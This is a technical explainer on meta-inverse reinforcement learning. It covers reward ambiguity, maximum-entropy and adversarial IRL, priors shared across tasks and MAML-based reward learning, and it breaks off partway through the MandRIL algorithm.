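# Meta-inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a new task's reward from one or a few demonstrations

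## Why can a reward not be read off a few demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. The goals take the form of a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and the learner looks for one that makes sense of the recorded behaviour. IRL suits tasks like driving, which most adults can do but hardly anyone could write a formula to score well. Meta-inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from 2018, uses recorded behaviour on many related tasks to learn what their rewards tend to look like, and then infers the reward of a new task from one or a few recordings. It addresses a weakness of ordinary IRL, which is that a handful of recordings fits a great many rewards, some of which make an agent behave badly once its surroundings change.

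The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a transition distribution $T(s' \mid s,a)$. The transition distribution, also called the dynamics, gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory $\tau$, a sequence of states and actions, whose return is its discounted total reward, $R(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$.

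Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for an optimal policy, one with the highest expected return. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations, which are trajectories produced by an expert, and tries to infer the reward. The expert may be a person, but in most experiments in this field it is a computed policy. For example, in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) trained an expert on the true reward and then hid that reward from the learner so that they could check the learner's answer.

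### Many rewards, one behaviour

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), called the central difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. For example, as Gleave and Habryka point out in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, because all policies earn the same return. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Better algorithms have not removed the difficulty, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which deals with very large populations of interacting agents, still starts from it.

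A subtler family of equivalent rewards comes from potential-based shaping. Pick any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and add the change in potential to the reward for each transition:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a trajectory of $T$ steps, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the first term fades over a long horizon. The second depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change. For example, take a corridor in which only the last cell gives a reward, and let $\Phi$ be minus the number of cells still to go. With $\gamma = 1$, shaping adds 1 for each step towards the end and subtracts 1 for each step back, so an agent gains nothing by pacing back and forth. In *Policy invariance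 under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this kind of shaping preserves the optimal policy, and that any other added term may change it unless one assumes more about the decision process.

Whether a learner can ignore shaping depends on how it writes the reward down. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say roughly that it can, while Fu and colleagues treat shaping as a serious problem. Both are right. A shaping term that refers to the state the agent reaches is harmless under any dynamics. A reward that depends only on the state and action has to build in the old dynamics, so in the corridor it becomes "1 point for pressing east". If the controls are swapped so that east moves the agent away from the end, this reward gives the agent points for walking the wrong way.

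Other ambiguities do change the optimal policy, but they don't appear in the demonstrations because they concern states the expert never visited. A reward can even produce good behaviour for reasons that have little to do with the task. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding by Kostrikov and colleagues about Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. If the robot receives a fixed positive reward per step until the episode ends, and zero afterwards, it learns something that looks like competent hopping.

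### Maximum-entropy IRL

Because of this degeneracy, a learner needs a rule for choosing among the candidate rewards. Nearly all work on meta-IRL uses the rule that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to model the routes of real drivers from noisy, imperfect data. Among all distributions over behaviour that match the data, the rule selects the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond the data.

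In an environment without randomness this gives a simple model of the expert. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its return:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\exp R_\theta(\tau)}{Z_\theta}, \qquad Z_\theta = \sum_{\tau'} \exp R_\theta(\tau').$$

Here $\theta$ are the adjustable parameters of the reward, and $Z_\theta$ is a sum over all possible trajectories that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A trajectory whose return is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. Bad trajectories are unlikely but never impossible, so a clumsy demonstration does not rule out a reward, which is important when modeling people.

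Fitting the reward is then ordinary maximum likelihood: find the $\theta$ that makes the demonstrations as probable as possible. Write the loss as the negative log-probability of the demonstrations, averaged over them. It equals $\log Z_\theta$ minus the average return of the demonstrations. To reduce it one needs its gradient. Differentiating the average return gives the expert's visits to each state and action, each multiplied by the effect of $\theta$ on the reward there. Differentiating $\log Z_\theta$ gives the same expression averaged over the model's own trajectories. The result is

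$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{loss} = \sum_{s,a} \big(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\mathcal D}(s,a)\big)\,\frac{\partial r_\theta(s,a)}{\partial \theta},$$

where $\mu_\pi$ is the visit count of the policy that the current reward implies, meaning how often on average (with discounting, if any) that policy passes through a state and action, and $\mu_{\mathcal D}$ is the visit count in the demonstrations. Gradient descent steps against this difference. It raises the reward where the expert went more often than the current policy goes, lowers it where the policy goes too often, and stops when the two sets of visits agree. After each step the learner has to work out the new policy and its visits, so one IRL problem contains a long series of planning problems.

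Gleave and Toyer explain that if the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions, and the policy learned by this procedure encounters those features as often as the expert does, then the policy earns as much true reward as the expert. This guarantee covers the policy in the expert's environment, but not the learned weights. When the reward is a neural network, the justification no longer holds, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

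### A fork with two routes

A case small enough to work by hand shows what happens to the method when demonstrations are few. An agent stands at a fork. The left route follows a dirt path and ends at the goal. The right route crosses grass and ends in an empty field. Give dirt the weight $w_d$ and the goal the weight $w_g$, fix grass and field at zero, and ignore discounting. The left route has return $u = w_d + w_g$, the right route has return 0, and the model gives

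$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{u}}{e^{u}+1}.$$

The expert goes left once, so the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-u})$, which depends on the weights for the goal and for dirt only through their sum. Optimising on this demonstration therefore cannot determine how much the expert likes the goal and how much it likes dirt.

Maximum likelihood also gives a bad estimate of the sum $u$. The probability of the demonstrated route is 0.50 at $u=0$, 0.88 at $u=2$, 0.993 at $u=5$ and 0.99995 at $u=10$. The loss therefore keeps falling as $u$ grows, and the estimate goes to infinity. This is overfitting, because a single observation leads to a model in which the expert never goes right. A hundred more trips to the left would not fix it. If one trip in ten went right, the estimate would be finite, at $\log 9$, or about 2.2, but the data would still not determine the split between dirt and goal.

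The split between the two weights depends on their starting values. Both weights lie on the left route, so the gradient for each is the policy's visits minus the demonstrated visits, which is $P(\text{left}) - 1$. Training therefore raises both by the same amount and preserves the difference between them. A learner that starts with both weights at zero ends with them equal, and one that starts with the goal 4 points above dirt keeps that gap. A penalty on large weights would keep their sum finite, but a penalty that treats both weights alike favours the even split, which is also an assumption rather than evidence from the demonstrations.

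None of this is visible while the world stays the same. If the world changes so that the grass route leads to the goal and the dirt path leads to the empty field, three rewards with the same sum, 4, give the following results.

| Weight of goal | Weight of dirt | Probability of the demonstrated route, old layout | Probability of heading for the goal, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 98% |
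| 2 | 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 2% |

Real problems are harder than the fork example. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019) liken fitting a reward to a few demonstrations to fitting a model of a whole probability distribution to a few examples, and they see little reason to expect such a fit to generalise. In the fork example, only the weights on dirt and goal could be confused with each other, but a neural network that computes rewards from images has vastly more weights. Earlier researchers kept the problem manageable by hand-picking a few relevant features, thereby supplying the missing knowledge themselves.

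Bayesian IRL keeps a probability for every reward that fits the demonstrations instead of choosing one, which reflects the ambiguity more faithfully. However, Gleave and Toyer judged in 2022 that it was hard to scale and that researchers had shown it working only in relatively simple environments, such as small decision processes with discrete states. Asking people directly which of two behaviours they prefer avoids the ambiguity but requires more mental effort from them.

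### Environments with chance in them

The exponential formula assumes that each action has a certain outcome. Multiplying each trajectory's weight by the probabilities of its transitions does not correct the formula for random outcomes. Gleave and Toyer show why with an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe two-step route, or try a shortcut that reaches the goal in one step half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Ignoring discounting, the shortcut's expected reward is −49.5, so no sensible expert would take it.

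The repaired formula gives a different result because it scores whole trajectories as if the agent could select them. If reward arrives with the move that reaches the goal, the lucky shortcut gets a weight of $\tfrac12 e^{1} \approx 1.36$, the unlucky one practically nothing, and the safe route $e^{\gamma}$. The lucky shortcut therefore outweighs the safe route once $\gamma$ is below about 0.31. In effect, the model treats the lucky outcome as one the agent can choose, with a penalty of $\log 2$, about 0.69 points of reward.

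The remedy is the maximum causal entropy principle of Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. "Causal" means that each action may depend on what has already happened and on nothing later. The policy then comes from a pair of equations that a computer can solve by working backwards from the end:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},$$

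with $\pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$. The agent can choose among actions, but it has to take the average over what each action leads to, so the −100 counts in full. The causal version also stops the model from giving credit for randomness that belongs to the environment. As the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains, that credit would otherwise draw policies towards the most unpredictable regions. In deterministic environments the causal and the plain version coincide, and the gradient keeps its form of policy visits minus demonstrated visits in both.

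### Adversarial IRL

Every step of the procedure so far needs the visit counts of the policy that the current reward implies. On a small grid with known dynamics, a computer can calculate them exactly. For a robot arm, the states are continuous, the transition probabilities are unknown, and the total $Z_\theta$ over all trajectories cannot be computed. Adversarial IRL (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues, replaces the calculation with sampling. Its design is based on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples while another learns to tell them from real data.

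In AIRL a policy produces the samples. A classifier looks at a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the expert, and it has a particular form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The learned function $f$ serves as the reward. The term $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the current policy gives to the action, which the learner can look up because the policy is its own. In each training iteration, the learner runs the policy in the environment to collect trajectories, then adjusts $f$ by logistic regression so that $D$ is high on the expert's state-action pairs and low on the policy's. It then improves the policy with any reinforcement-learning method, using $\log D - \log(1-D)$ as the training signal at each step.

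Since $D/(1-D)$ equals $\exp f(s,a)$ divided by $\pi(a \mid s)$, that signal equals $f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Summed along a trajectory, it is the total of $f$ plus a bonus for unpredictable actions, which is what a maximum-entropy expert with reward $f$ would maximise. Improving the policy therefore approximates the planning step by trial and error.

The dynamics cancel for a related reason. A trajectory's probability under the reward model and its probability under the policy contain the same transition factors, so the classifier's comparison of the two doesn't depend on them. The learner still has to run the policy somewhere, but Gleave and Habryka note that a simulator of the environment is enough.

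When training succeeds, the policy matches the expert, the classifier outputs one half everywhere, and $f$ equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. This $f$ rewards the agent for doing what the expert did under the old dynamics, which is the "press east" problem again. Fu and colleagues therefore write $f = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$, where $g$ is a reward that depends only on the state and $h$ absorbs the shaping. If the true reward also depends only on the state, and the dynamics are deterministic and meet a further technical condition, $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant. Gleave and Toyer stress that many of the key results hold only in deterministic environments.

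Even there, recovering the reward assumes that the learner has matched the expert's policy, which is hard to do from a single trajectory. A flexible classifier can learn to recognise the one trajectory it has seen, much as the sum of weights at the fork grew without bound. AIRL removes the need for known dynamics but does not address the shortage of demonstrations.

### The few-shot problem

Research on that shortage borrows terms from meta-learning, the study of how experience with many tasks can speed up learning on the next one. Here a task is a decision problem with its own reward function, and related tasks usually share their states, actions and dynamics. Xu and colleagues give the example of a home robot that may have to go to different places on different days but should always avoid obstacles and keep a reasonable distance from people. They assume that every task is drawn from a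 probability distribution, called the task distribution, and that there is a meta-training set of tasks with demonstrations for each.

During meta-training, the learner uses these tasks to form a prior over rewards, which is its estimate of a new task's reward before it has any demonstrations of that task. At meta-test, it receives $K$ demonstrations of a new task from the same distribution, where $K$ is one or a few. Adaptation combines the prior with these demonstrations to infer the new task's reward. The natural baseline is learning from scratch, which starts from random parameters and uses only the new task's demonstrations. Negative transfer occurs when learning from the other tasks makes the result worse than this baseline.

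Reproducing the $K$ demonstrations is a weak test of the inferred reward, because all three rewards in the table pass it. A better test, which Fu and colleagues applied to ordinary IRL, is to train a new policy on the inferred reward in an altered environment and measure the true reward it earns. This test also works for a few-shot learner, with a rearranged layout or changed dynamics. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, state the target formally as an inferred reward with the same set of optimal policies as the true one. That standard allows a difference in scale, but mistaking dirt for the goal is still an error.

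At the fork, collecting more demonstrations in the same layout adds nothing about the split. The learner needs to watch the expert in a layout where dirt and goal lie on different routes, and in general it needs demonstrations that cover every variation that matters. Xu and colleagues consider this impractical, giving the example of a robot that must learn to open every type of door knob. Yu and colleagues say the same about demonstrating navigation to every possible target. If each task is learned alone, the number of demonstrations needed also grows in proportion to the number of tasks, as Gleave and Habryka observe.

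Human demonstrations can cost little to collect when people already do the task and only need to be recorded. Gleave and Toyer point out that car makers can learn from their customers' driving at little cost, and in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) trained a model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers. Demonstrations become expensive when a person has to stage each variation on purpose, for instance by steering a robot arm by remote control through one door after another. Gleave and Habryka state that eliciting human demonstrations is costly but give no figure, and they used a planner to generate the demonstrations for their own gridworld experiments.

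## How can demonstrations of other tasks help with a new one?

Demonstrations of other tasks help when the tasks have something in common. The home robot should avoid obstacles on every errand, so a learner with recordings of many errands does not have to relearn this from its one recording of a new errand. If the rewards are unrelated, as Gleave and Habryka say, no method does better than running ordinary IRL on each task separately. For related tasks, they proposed a simple method that estimates all the rewards together and pulls each one towards their average.

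### A shared average

The method starts from maximum causal entropy IRL with a linear reward. Each state and action has a list of features $F(s,a)$, and task $i$ has a list of weights $\theta_i$, so that its reward is $\theta_i^\top F(s,a)$. Gleave and Habryka assume that the weights of most tasks lie close to the mean over all tasks, $\bar\theta$. For task $i$, with $N$ demonstrations $\tau_i^{(1)},\dots,\tau_i^{(N)}$, the learner then maximises

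$$J_i(\theta_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P\big(\tau_i^{(j)} \mid \theta_i\big) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta_i - \bar\theta \rVert^2 .$$

The sum measures how well the reward explains the demonstrations. The last term penalizes the squared distance from the mean, and the positive number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This penalty is a Gaussian prior in another form. Suppose that each task's weights come independently from a bell curve centred on $\bar\theta$ with variance $\sigma^2$. Before any demonstration, the probability density of $\theta_i$ is then proportional to $\exp(-\lVert\theta_i-\bar\theta\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$. Bayes' rule multiplies this density by the probability of the demonstrations, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

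$$\log p(\theta_i \mid \text{demonstrations}) = \sum_{j} \log P\big(\tau_i^{(j)} \mid \theta_i\big) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert\theta_i-\bar\theta\rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

Apart from the constant, this is $J_i$ with $\lambda = 1/\sigma^2$. Maximising $J_i$ therefore gives the most probable reward given the prior and the demonstrations. A larger $\lambda$ means a narrower prior, which corresponds to assuming that tasks are more alike. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the prior widens until it has no effect, and the method becomes learning from scratch.

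Gleave and Habryka's printed formula has a plus sign before the penalty, which must be a slip. Maximising that formula would drive the tasks apart, and minimising it would make the demonstrations as improbable as possible. Their gradient has the minus sign:

$$\nabla J_i = F(\tau_i) - F(\pi) - \lambda(\theta_i - \bar\theta).$$

Here $F(\tau_i)$ is the discounted total of each feature in an average demonstration, and $F(\pi)$ is the same total for the policy that the current reward implies. The first two terms match the policy's visits to those in the demonstrations, as in ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. The third is a pull towards the mean that grows with distance from it.

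The two formulas also don't match because the objective sums the demonstrations while the gradient averages them. With the sum, twenty demonstrations have twenty times the weight of one while the prior's weight stays fixed, so the prior matters less as evidence accumulates, as Bayes' rule requires. With the average, the prior's relative weight stays the same however many demonstrations there are.

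The learner doesn't know $\bar\theta$ in advance, so at each step it uses the average of its current estimates for all the tasks. This is exact for the joint problem. When the penalties of all tasks are summed and differentiated, the terms that come from the average changing with the estimates cancel, because deviations from an average sum to zero.

### What the prior is worth

A reward with a single unknown weight shows how much a prior of this kind can save. Let the weight vary between tasks around a known mean with a standard deviation of 0.5, and let each demonstration of the new task give a noisy reading of its weight, with a standard deviation of 1. From scratch, the best estimate after $n$ demonstrations is the average reading, and its expected squared error is $1/n$. With the prior, $\lambda = 1/0.5^2 = 4$. The best estimate is then

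$$\frac{4 \times \text{mean} + \text{sum of the readings}}{4+n},$$

with an expected squared error of $1/(4+n)$. The prior counts for as much as four demonstrations.

| Demonstrations of the new task | Error from scratch | Error with the prior | Share of the estimate that comes from the new demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no estimate | 0.25 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 50% |
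| 20 | 0.05 | 0.042 | 83% |

After one demonstration the prior cuts the error to a fifth, and after twenty it saves only a sixth.

The table assumes the learner knows the mean. If it has to estimate the mean from two other tasks, the error after one demonstration rises from 0.2 to 0.27, even with unlimited recordings of those tasks, because two tasks give only a rough estimate of the mean. With ten other tasks, the error is 0.22. All these figures also assume that the new task comes from the same distribution as the others. If it is far outside that distribution, pulling the estimate towards the mean can make it less accurate.

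A real demonstration does not measure a weight directly. The single trip to the left at the fork gave information only about the sum of the weights for dirt and goal, and the estimate of that sum grew without bound. Adding the penalty with $\lambda = 1$ keeps the estimates finite. If the mean over other tasks is 4 for the goal and 0 for dirt, one trip to the left gives estimates of about 4.02 and 0.02, and the agent will still head for the goal after the layout changes. If the mean is zero for both, the estimates are 0.34 each, and the learner cannot tell whether the expert wanted the dirt or the goal.

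The other tasks therefore have to supply the gap between goal and dirt, and they can do so only if some of their demonstrations separate the two, for instance because experts with other destinations don't go out of their way to walk on dirt. If the goal were at the end of a dirt path in every recorded task, the mean would be as ambiguous as a single task.

### Gold, silver and lava

Gleave and Habryka tested the method on a 9 by 9 grid where each cell is a wall, dirt, grass, lava, gold or silver. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. The three tasks have the same reward weights for dirt, grass and lava. Reward A favours silver and is neutral about gold, reward B does the opposite, and reward A+B favours both.

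The learner received 1,000 demonstrations for each of two tasks and between 1 and 100 for the third, new task. A maximum causal entropy planner generated all of them, so the experts behaved exactly as the method assumes. The learner did not receive terrain types as features and had to learn a separate reward for every cell, which makes learning from a few trajectories harder.

With the penalty, two demonstrations of the new task were enough to learn a near-optimal policy in all five random seeds (repeat runs with different random numbers), and one was enough in the best seed. Single-task IRL needed 50 or more even in its best seed, and several of its seeds still earned a negative total reward after 100. The main figure shows only the best of the five seeds for each method, which makes all the methods look better than they typically were. The abstract's claim of success after a single demonstration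 is also based on the best seed, so two demonstrations is a safer estimate.

With no demonstrations of the new task, every method in the experiment failed on A and on B, as expected if the learner follows the average reward of the other tasks. When A is the new task, the others are B and A+B, and both reward gold. If a rewarded metal counts as 1 and a neutral one as 0, gold averages 1 and silver one half, so the learner goes after gold, which is neutral in A.

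The second method that failed was pooling, in which Gleave and Habryka fitted one reward to all the demonstrations together. This worked on A+B, because a policy that is optimal for A or for B is nearly optimal for A+B. On A and B separately, pooling never earned a positive reward, even in the best seed. A single demonstration of the new task is one of 2,001 in the pool, and even 100 make up less than 5%, so they barely affect the fitted reward.

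Gleave and Habryka reasonably conclude that the learner must get a great deal of information from one or two trajectories, since the other tasks alone were not enough. But the 2,000 other demonstrations had already covered dirt, grass and lava, so those trajectories mainly had to show which metal the expert wanted. The learner was also scored on the same grid as the demonstrations. Because it assigned rewards to cells rather than to kinds of ground, nothing it learned would carry over to a grid with the gold and lava in other places.

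The strength of the penalty mattered most when demonstrations were scarce. Gleave and Habryka tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 1. With few trajectories, both the weakest and the strongest penalties gave results that varied widely between seeds. They conjecture that the strongest made the result too sensitive to which trajectories the learner saw from the other tasks. The middle value, 0.1, had the highest mean and the lowest variance, so they used it for the main comparison, which involved the same three tasks. With 20 trajectories, every setting was close to optimal.

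Similarly, in the one-weight example, a penalty ten times too strong raises the error only slightly after one demonstration, from 0.2 to 0.24. After twenty demonstrations, it gives an error of 0.12, more than double that of learning from scratch. Someone with two demonstrations of a new task has no obvious way to tune $\lambda$ on them, so its value also has to come from other tasks.

### The Bayesian calculation behind the average

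The idea of learning a prior over rewards is older than this method. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) treated the prior as unknown and placed a distribution, called a hyperprior, over possible priors. Each task's reward is drawn from the unknown prior, along with a number that measures how reliably the expert picks the better action. Bayesian inference then uses the demonstrations to update beliefs about each reward and about the prior they share. The same mathematics covers one expert doing many tasks and many experts doing the same task with different preferences.

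Their simplest algorithm draws a prior from the hyperprior, then draws a reward for every task from that prior. It solves each task's decision problem and calculates how probable that task's demonstrations are under the solution. It repeats this many times and averages the samples, weighting each by the product of its probabilities over all the tasks.

The approach worked on small problems. In decision problems with random dynamics, 20 tasks and one 50-step demonstration per task, a variant of this model inferred policies that lost less reward than the demonstrator's own. The gain increased with the number of tasks. An earlier method of theirs, which assumed that all the demonstrations shared one reward, slowly got worse as tasks were added, much like Gleave and Habryka's pooled baseline.

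Multiplying the probabilities is also the algorithm's weakness, because a guess gets substantial weight only if its rewards suit every task at once. If a random reward suits any one task one time in ten, a joint guess suits all 20 tasks about one time in $10^{20}$. Longer demonstrations make this worse because fewer random rewards explain them. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf found the sampler very inefficient when there was more data, so they proposed a second model that first samples policies that fit the demonstrations and then looks for rewards under which those policies are nearly optimal. It worked much better with long demonstrations, but it still has to compare every sampled policy with the optimal one for every candidate reward.

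Gleave and Habryka considered the inference intractable even for decision processes of moderate size. Most of the computation goes into planning. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the probability of the demonstrations under a sampled reward depends on the policy that the reward implies, so each new sample requires solving another decision problem.

Later samplers are less wasteful. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a sampler proposing rewards by random jumps rejects most large jumps, while small jumps produce nearly identical samples. The paper's sampler, ValueWalk, uses the gradient of the posterior to propose distant but still plausible samples. It works mainly with the long-run values of actions and converts them to rewards afterwards. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*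 (2025) uses ValueWalk, the faster of its two samplers, in an environment where each state has its own random reward.

Problems in this line of work remain small. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) used a 10 by 10 grid and ran 100 rounds of planning updates for every reward evaluated. Sorting 20 demonstrations between two types of expert took a little over two minutes.

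In comparison, Gleave and Habryka's method keeps one current reward per task and solves one planning problem per task at each gradient step. It doesn't measure uncertainty, since it returns a single reward with no indication of how many others would have done nearly as well. It also needs known dynamics and a planner, and they used a grid no larger than Katupilla and Lakshminath's. It has an advantage in scale because maximum-entropy IRL already had extensions to continuous control, such as adversarial IRL, while the Bayesian methods had none.

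### Sharing directions instead of an average

A shared average suits tasks that cluster around a typical one. Commuters do not cluster this way if some care mostly about speed, others about cost and others about crowding. They share a short list of concerns, but each weighs them differently. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) built their method on this kind of structure.

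One method arranges the experts' behaviour in a table with one row per task and one column per state and action. Each entry is the log-odds of taking that action rather than a fixed reference action. The method assumes that every row is a weighted mix of the same $k$ patterns, where $k$ is much smaller than the number of tasks. It fits the patterns and weights to all the demonstrations at once, converts each pattern into a reward, and mixes those rewards with the same weights to get each task's reward. The slow conversion step runs $k$ times instead of once per task. With 128 tasks, the method was 4 to 13 times faster than a per-task method that uses the same conversion.

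A task then doesn't need demonstrations in every state, provided that other tasks visit the missing ones. However many visits a state gets, the tasks that visit it must between them vary in all $k$ directions. If only commuters who care about speed ever use a station, we can't learn from their choices there how crowding at that station would affect anyone. Tran and colleagues tested this by deleting observations at selected states from the tasks that contributed most to one direction, and deleting equal numbers from comparison states without regard to direction. The error grew mainly in the targeted direction. The other tasks at the fork must also vary in all $k$ directions between them.

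They compared the methods in simulations of navigation through rooms, highway driving and a recommender system. They measured the correlation between inferred and true rewards in states that a task's own demonstrations never reached but other tasks' demonstrations did. The results below are for 128 tasks with 500 decisions per task.

| Simulation | Shared patterns | Each task alone |
|---|---|---|
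| Highway driving | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Room navigation | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Recommender | 0.78 | 0.18 |

The advantage was largest when data were scarce. In the highway tasks, learning each task alone did nearly as well with 10,000 decisions per task. Pooled methods did poorly throughout, as in the gridworld. In the recommender, Tran and colleagues also changed the environment so that it offered less of each user's favourite genre. As users spent more time in unfamiliar states, the return from the shared-pattern rewards held steady, while the return from the two per-task methods fell by about 17 percentage points for each additional tenth of their time spent there.

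These results support the general idea more than they support learning from one or two demonstrations. The smallest budget in the comparison was 100 decisions per task, and the main experiments fitted all the tasks jointly. In principle a new task adds only $k$ mixing weights to estimate, far fewer than one weight per cell. The method also resolves the shaping ambiguity by assuming that all true rewards satisfy a known normalisation. All the environments were synthetic, and Tran and colleagues list validation on real behaviour as an open problem.

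### Why the average fails for neural networks

With a linear reward, distance between weights has a clear meaning. In Gleave and Habryka's grid, changing one weight by 1 changes the reward of one cell by 1. When a neural network computes the reward, a small change in some parameters can have a large effect on the predicted reward, while a large change in others has hardly any. Gleave and Habryka therefore advise against using the same penalty to pull each network's parameters towards the mean of all the networks' parameters.

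For example, a network with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, might give a reward of $a \times b \times x$ for an input $x$. With $a = 100$ and $b = 0.01$, the reward is $x$. Adding 0.1 to $a$ makes it $1.001x$, and adding 0.1 to $b$ makes it $11x$. The penalty is the same for both changes.

Averaging parameters can also fail because different parameters can give the same reward. Suppose two networks compute the reward $abx$, one with $a = 1$ and $b = 4$, and the other with $a = 4$ and $b = 1$. Both rewards equal $4x$, so the tasks are identical, yet the penalty is large because the parameters are far apart. Averaging the parameters gives $a = b = 2.5$ and a reward of $6.25x$, which neither task has. The problem is worse in large networks, where reordering the hidden units leaves the output unchanged, so two networks trained separately may compute similar rewards with parameters that do not correspond.

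A prior for neural-network rewards therefore has to account for how changing the parameters during training affects the reward. For adversarial IRL, Gleave and Habryka proposed learning starting parameters from which a few steps of training on a new task's demonstrations lead to a good reward.

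## How is a starting reward learned that adapts in a few gradient steps?

The idea of learning a starting point comes from model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). Some earlier meta-learners were recurrent networks that took in a task's whole dataset at once. MAML instead learns each task by ordinary gradient descent and changes only the initial parameters. It is called "model-agnostic" because it works with any model that learns by gradient descent.

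Let $\theta$ be the shared starting parameters. For each training task $i$, the learner takes a few examples, computes their loss $L_i^{\text{tr}}$, and makes an inner update:

$$\varphi_i = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{tr}}(\theta).$$

The number $\alpha$ is the inner step size, and $\varphi_i$ are the parameters adapted to task $i$. The learner then computes the loss of $\varphi_i$ on other examples from the same task, $L_i^{\text{test}}$. The outer update changes the starting point to make that loss smaller:

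$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\,\nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{test}}(\varphi_i).$$

Each training task thus serves as practice for adapting to a new one. *Learning to Forget for Meta-Learning* (2019) describes the loss on the new examples as feedback on how well the adapted weights generalise. The learner measures this loss at $\varphi_i$ but updates $\theta$, so it has to calculate how changing $\theta$ would have changed the result of the inner step. Finn, Abbeel and Levine call this a gradient through a gradient.

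### Why the best start is not the average solution

The start with the lowest total loss over all the tasks is not necessarily the best one to adapt from, as an example with two tasks and a single parameter shows. Task A has the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$, which is lowest at 0. Task B has the loss $\tfrac32(\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1 and has three times the curvature of Task A's. The sum of the two losses is lowest at 0.75.

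Now let the learner take one inner step of size 0.3. In A the step removes 30% of the distance to the optimum, and in B, because of the higher curvature, it removes 90%. The total loss after the step is

$$\tfrac12(0.7\,\theta)^2 + \tfrac32\big(0.1\,(\theta-1)\big)^2,$$

which is lowest at $0.03/0.52$, or about 0.058. The best start lies almost on top of A's solution because the learner can recover from a bad start in B but not in A.

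Before any adaptation, the total loss is 1.33 for the start at 0.058 and 0.375 for the start at 0.75. After one step, the losses are about 0.014 and 0.139. The best start depends on the step size $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, the best start moves to 0.75, since a learner that can't adapt needs the best compromise between the tasks. At $\alpha = 1/3$, one step solves B exactly and the best start is 0.

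A starting reward therefore doesn't have to be good for any task. Xu and colleagues explain that following the mean gradient over all the tasks would produce the single reward that works best across them, while they want one that adapts quickly to each task.

### MandRIL

Xu and colleagues applied MAML to maximum-entropy IRL in an algorithm called MandRIL (Meta Reward and Intention Learning), which they circulated in 2018 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. MandRIL uses demonstrations as the examples, and the loss is their negative log-probability under the reward. A neural network takes an image of the environment and outputs a reward for each cell of a grid.

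The algorithm starts from random parameters $\theta$ and repeats this round:

1. Draw a batch of training tasks and, for each task, a few demonstrations for the inner step.
2. Count how often these demonstrations visit each state.
3. Solve for the maximum-entropy policy under the current reward $r_\theta$ by dynamic programming, and compute its visit counts.
4. Take the inner step to $\varphi$, using the usual maximum-entropy gradient (the policy's visits minus the demonstrated ones) and backpropagation through the network.
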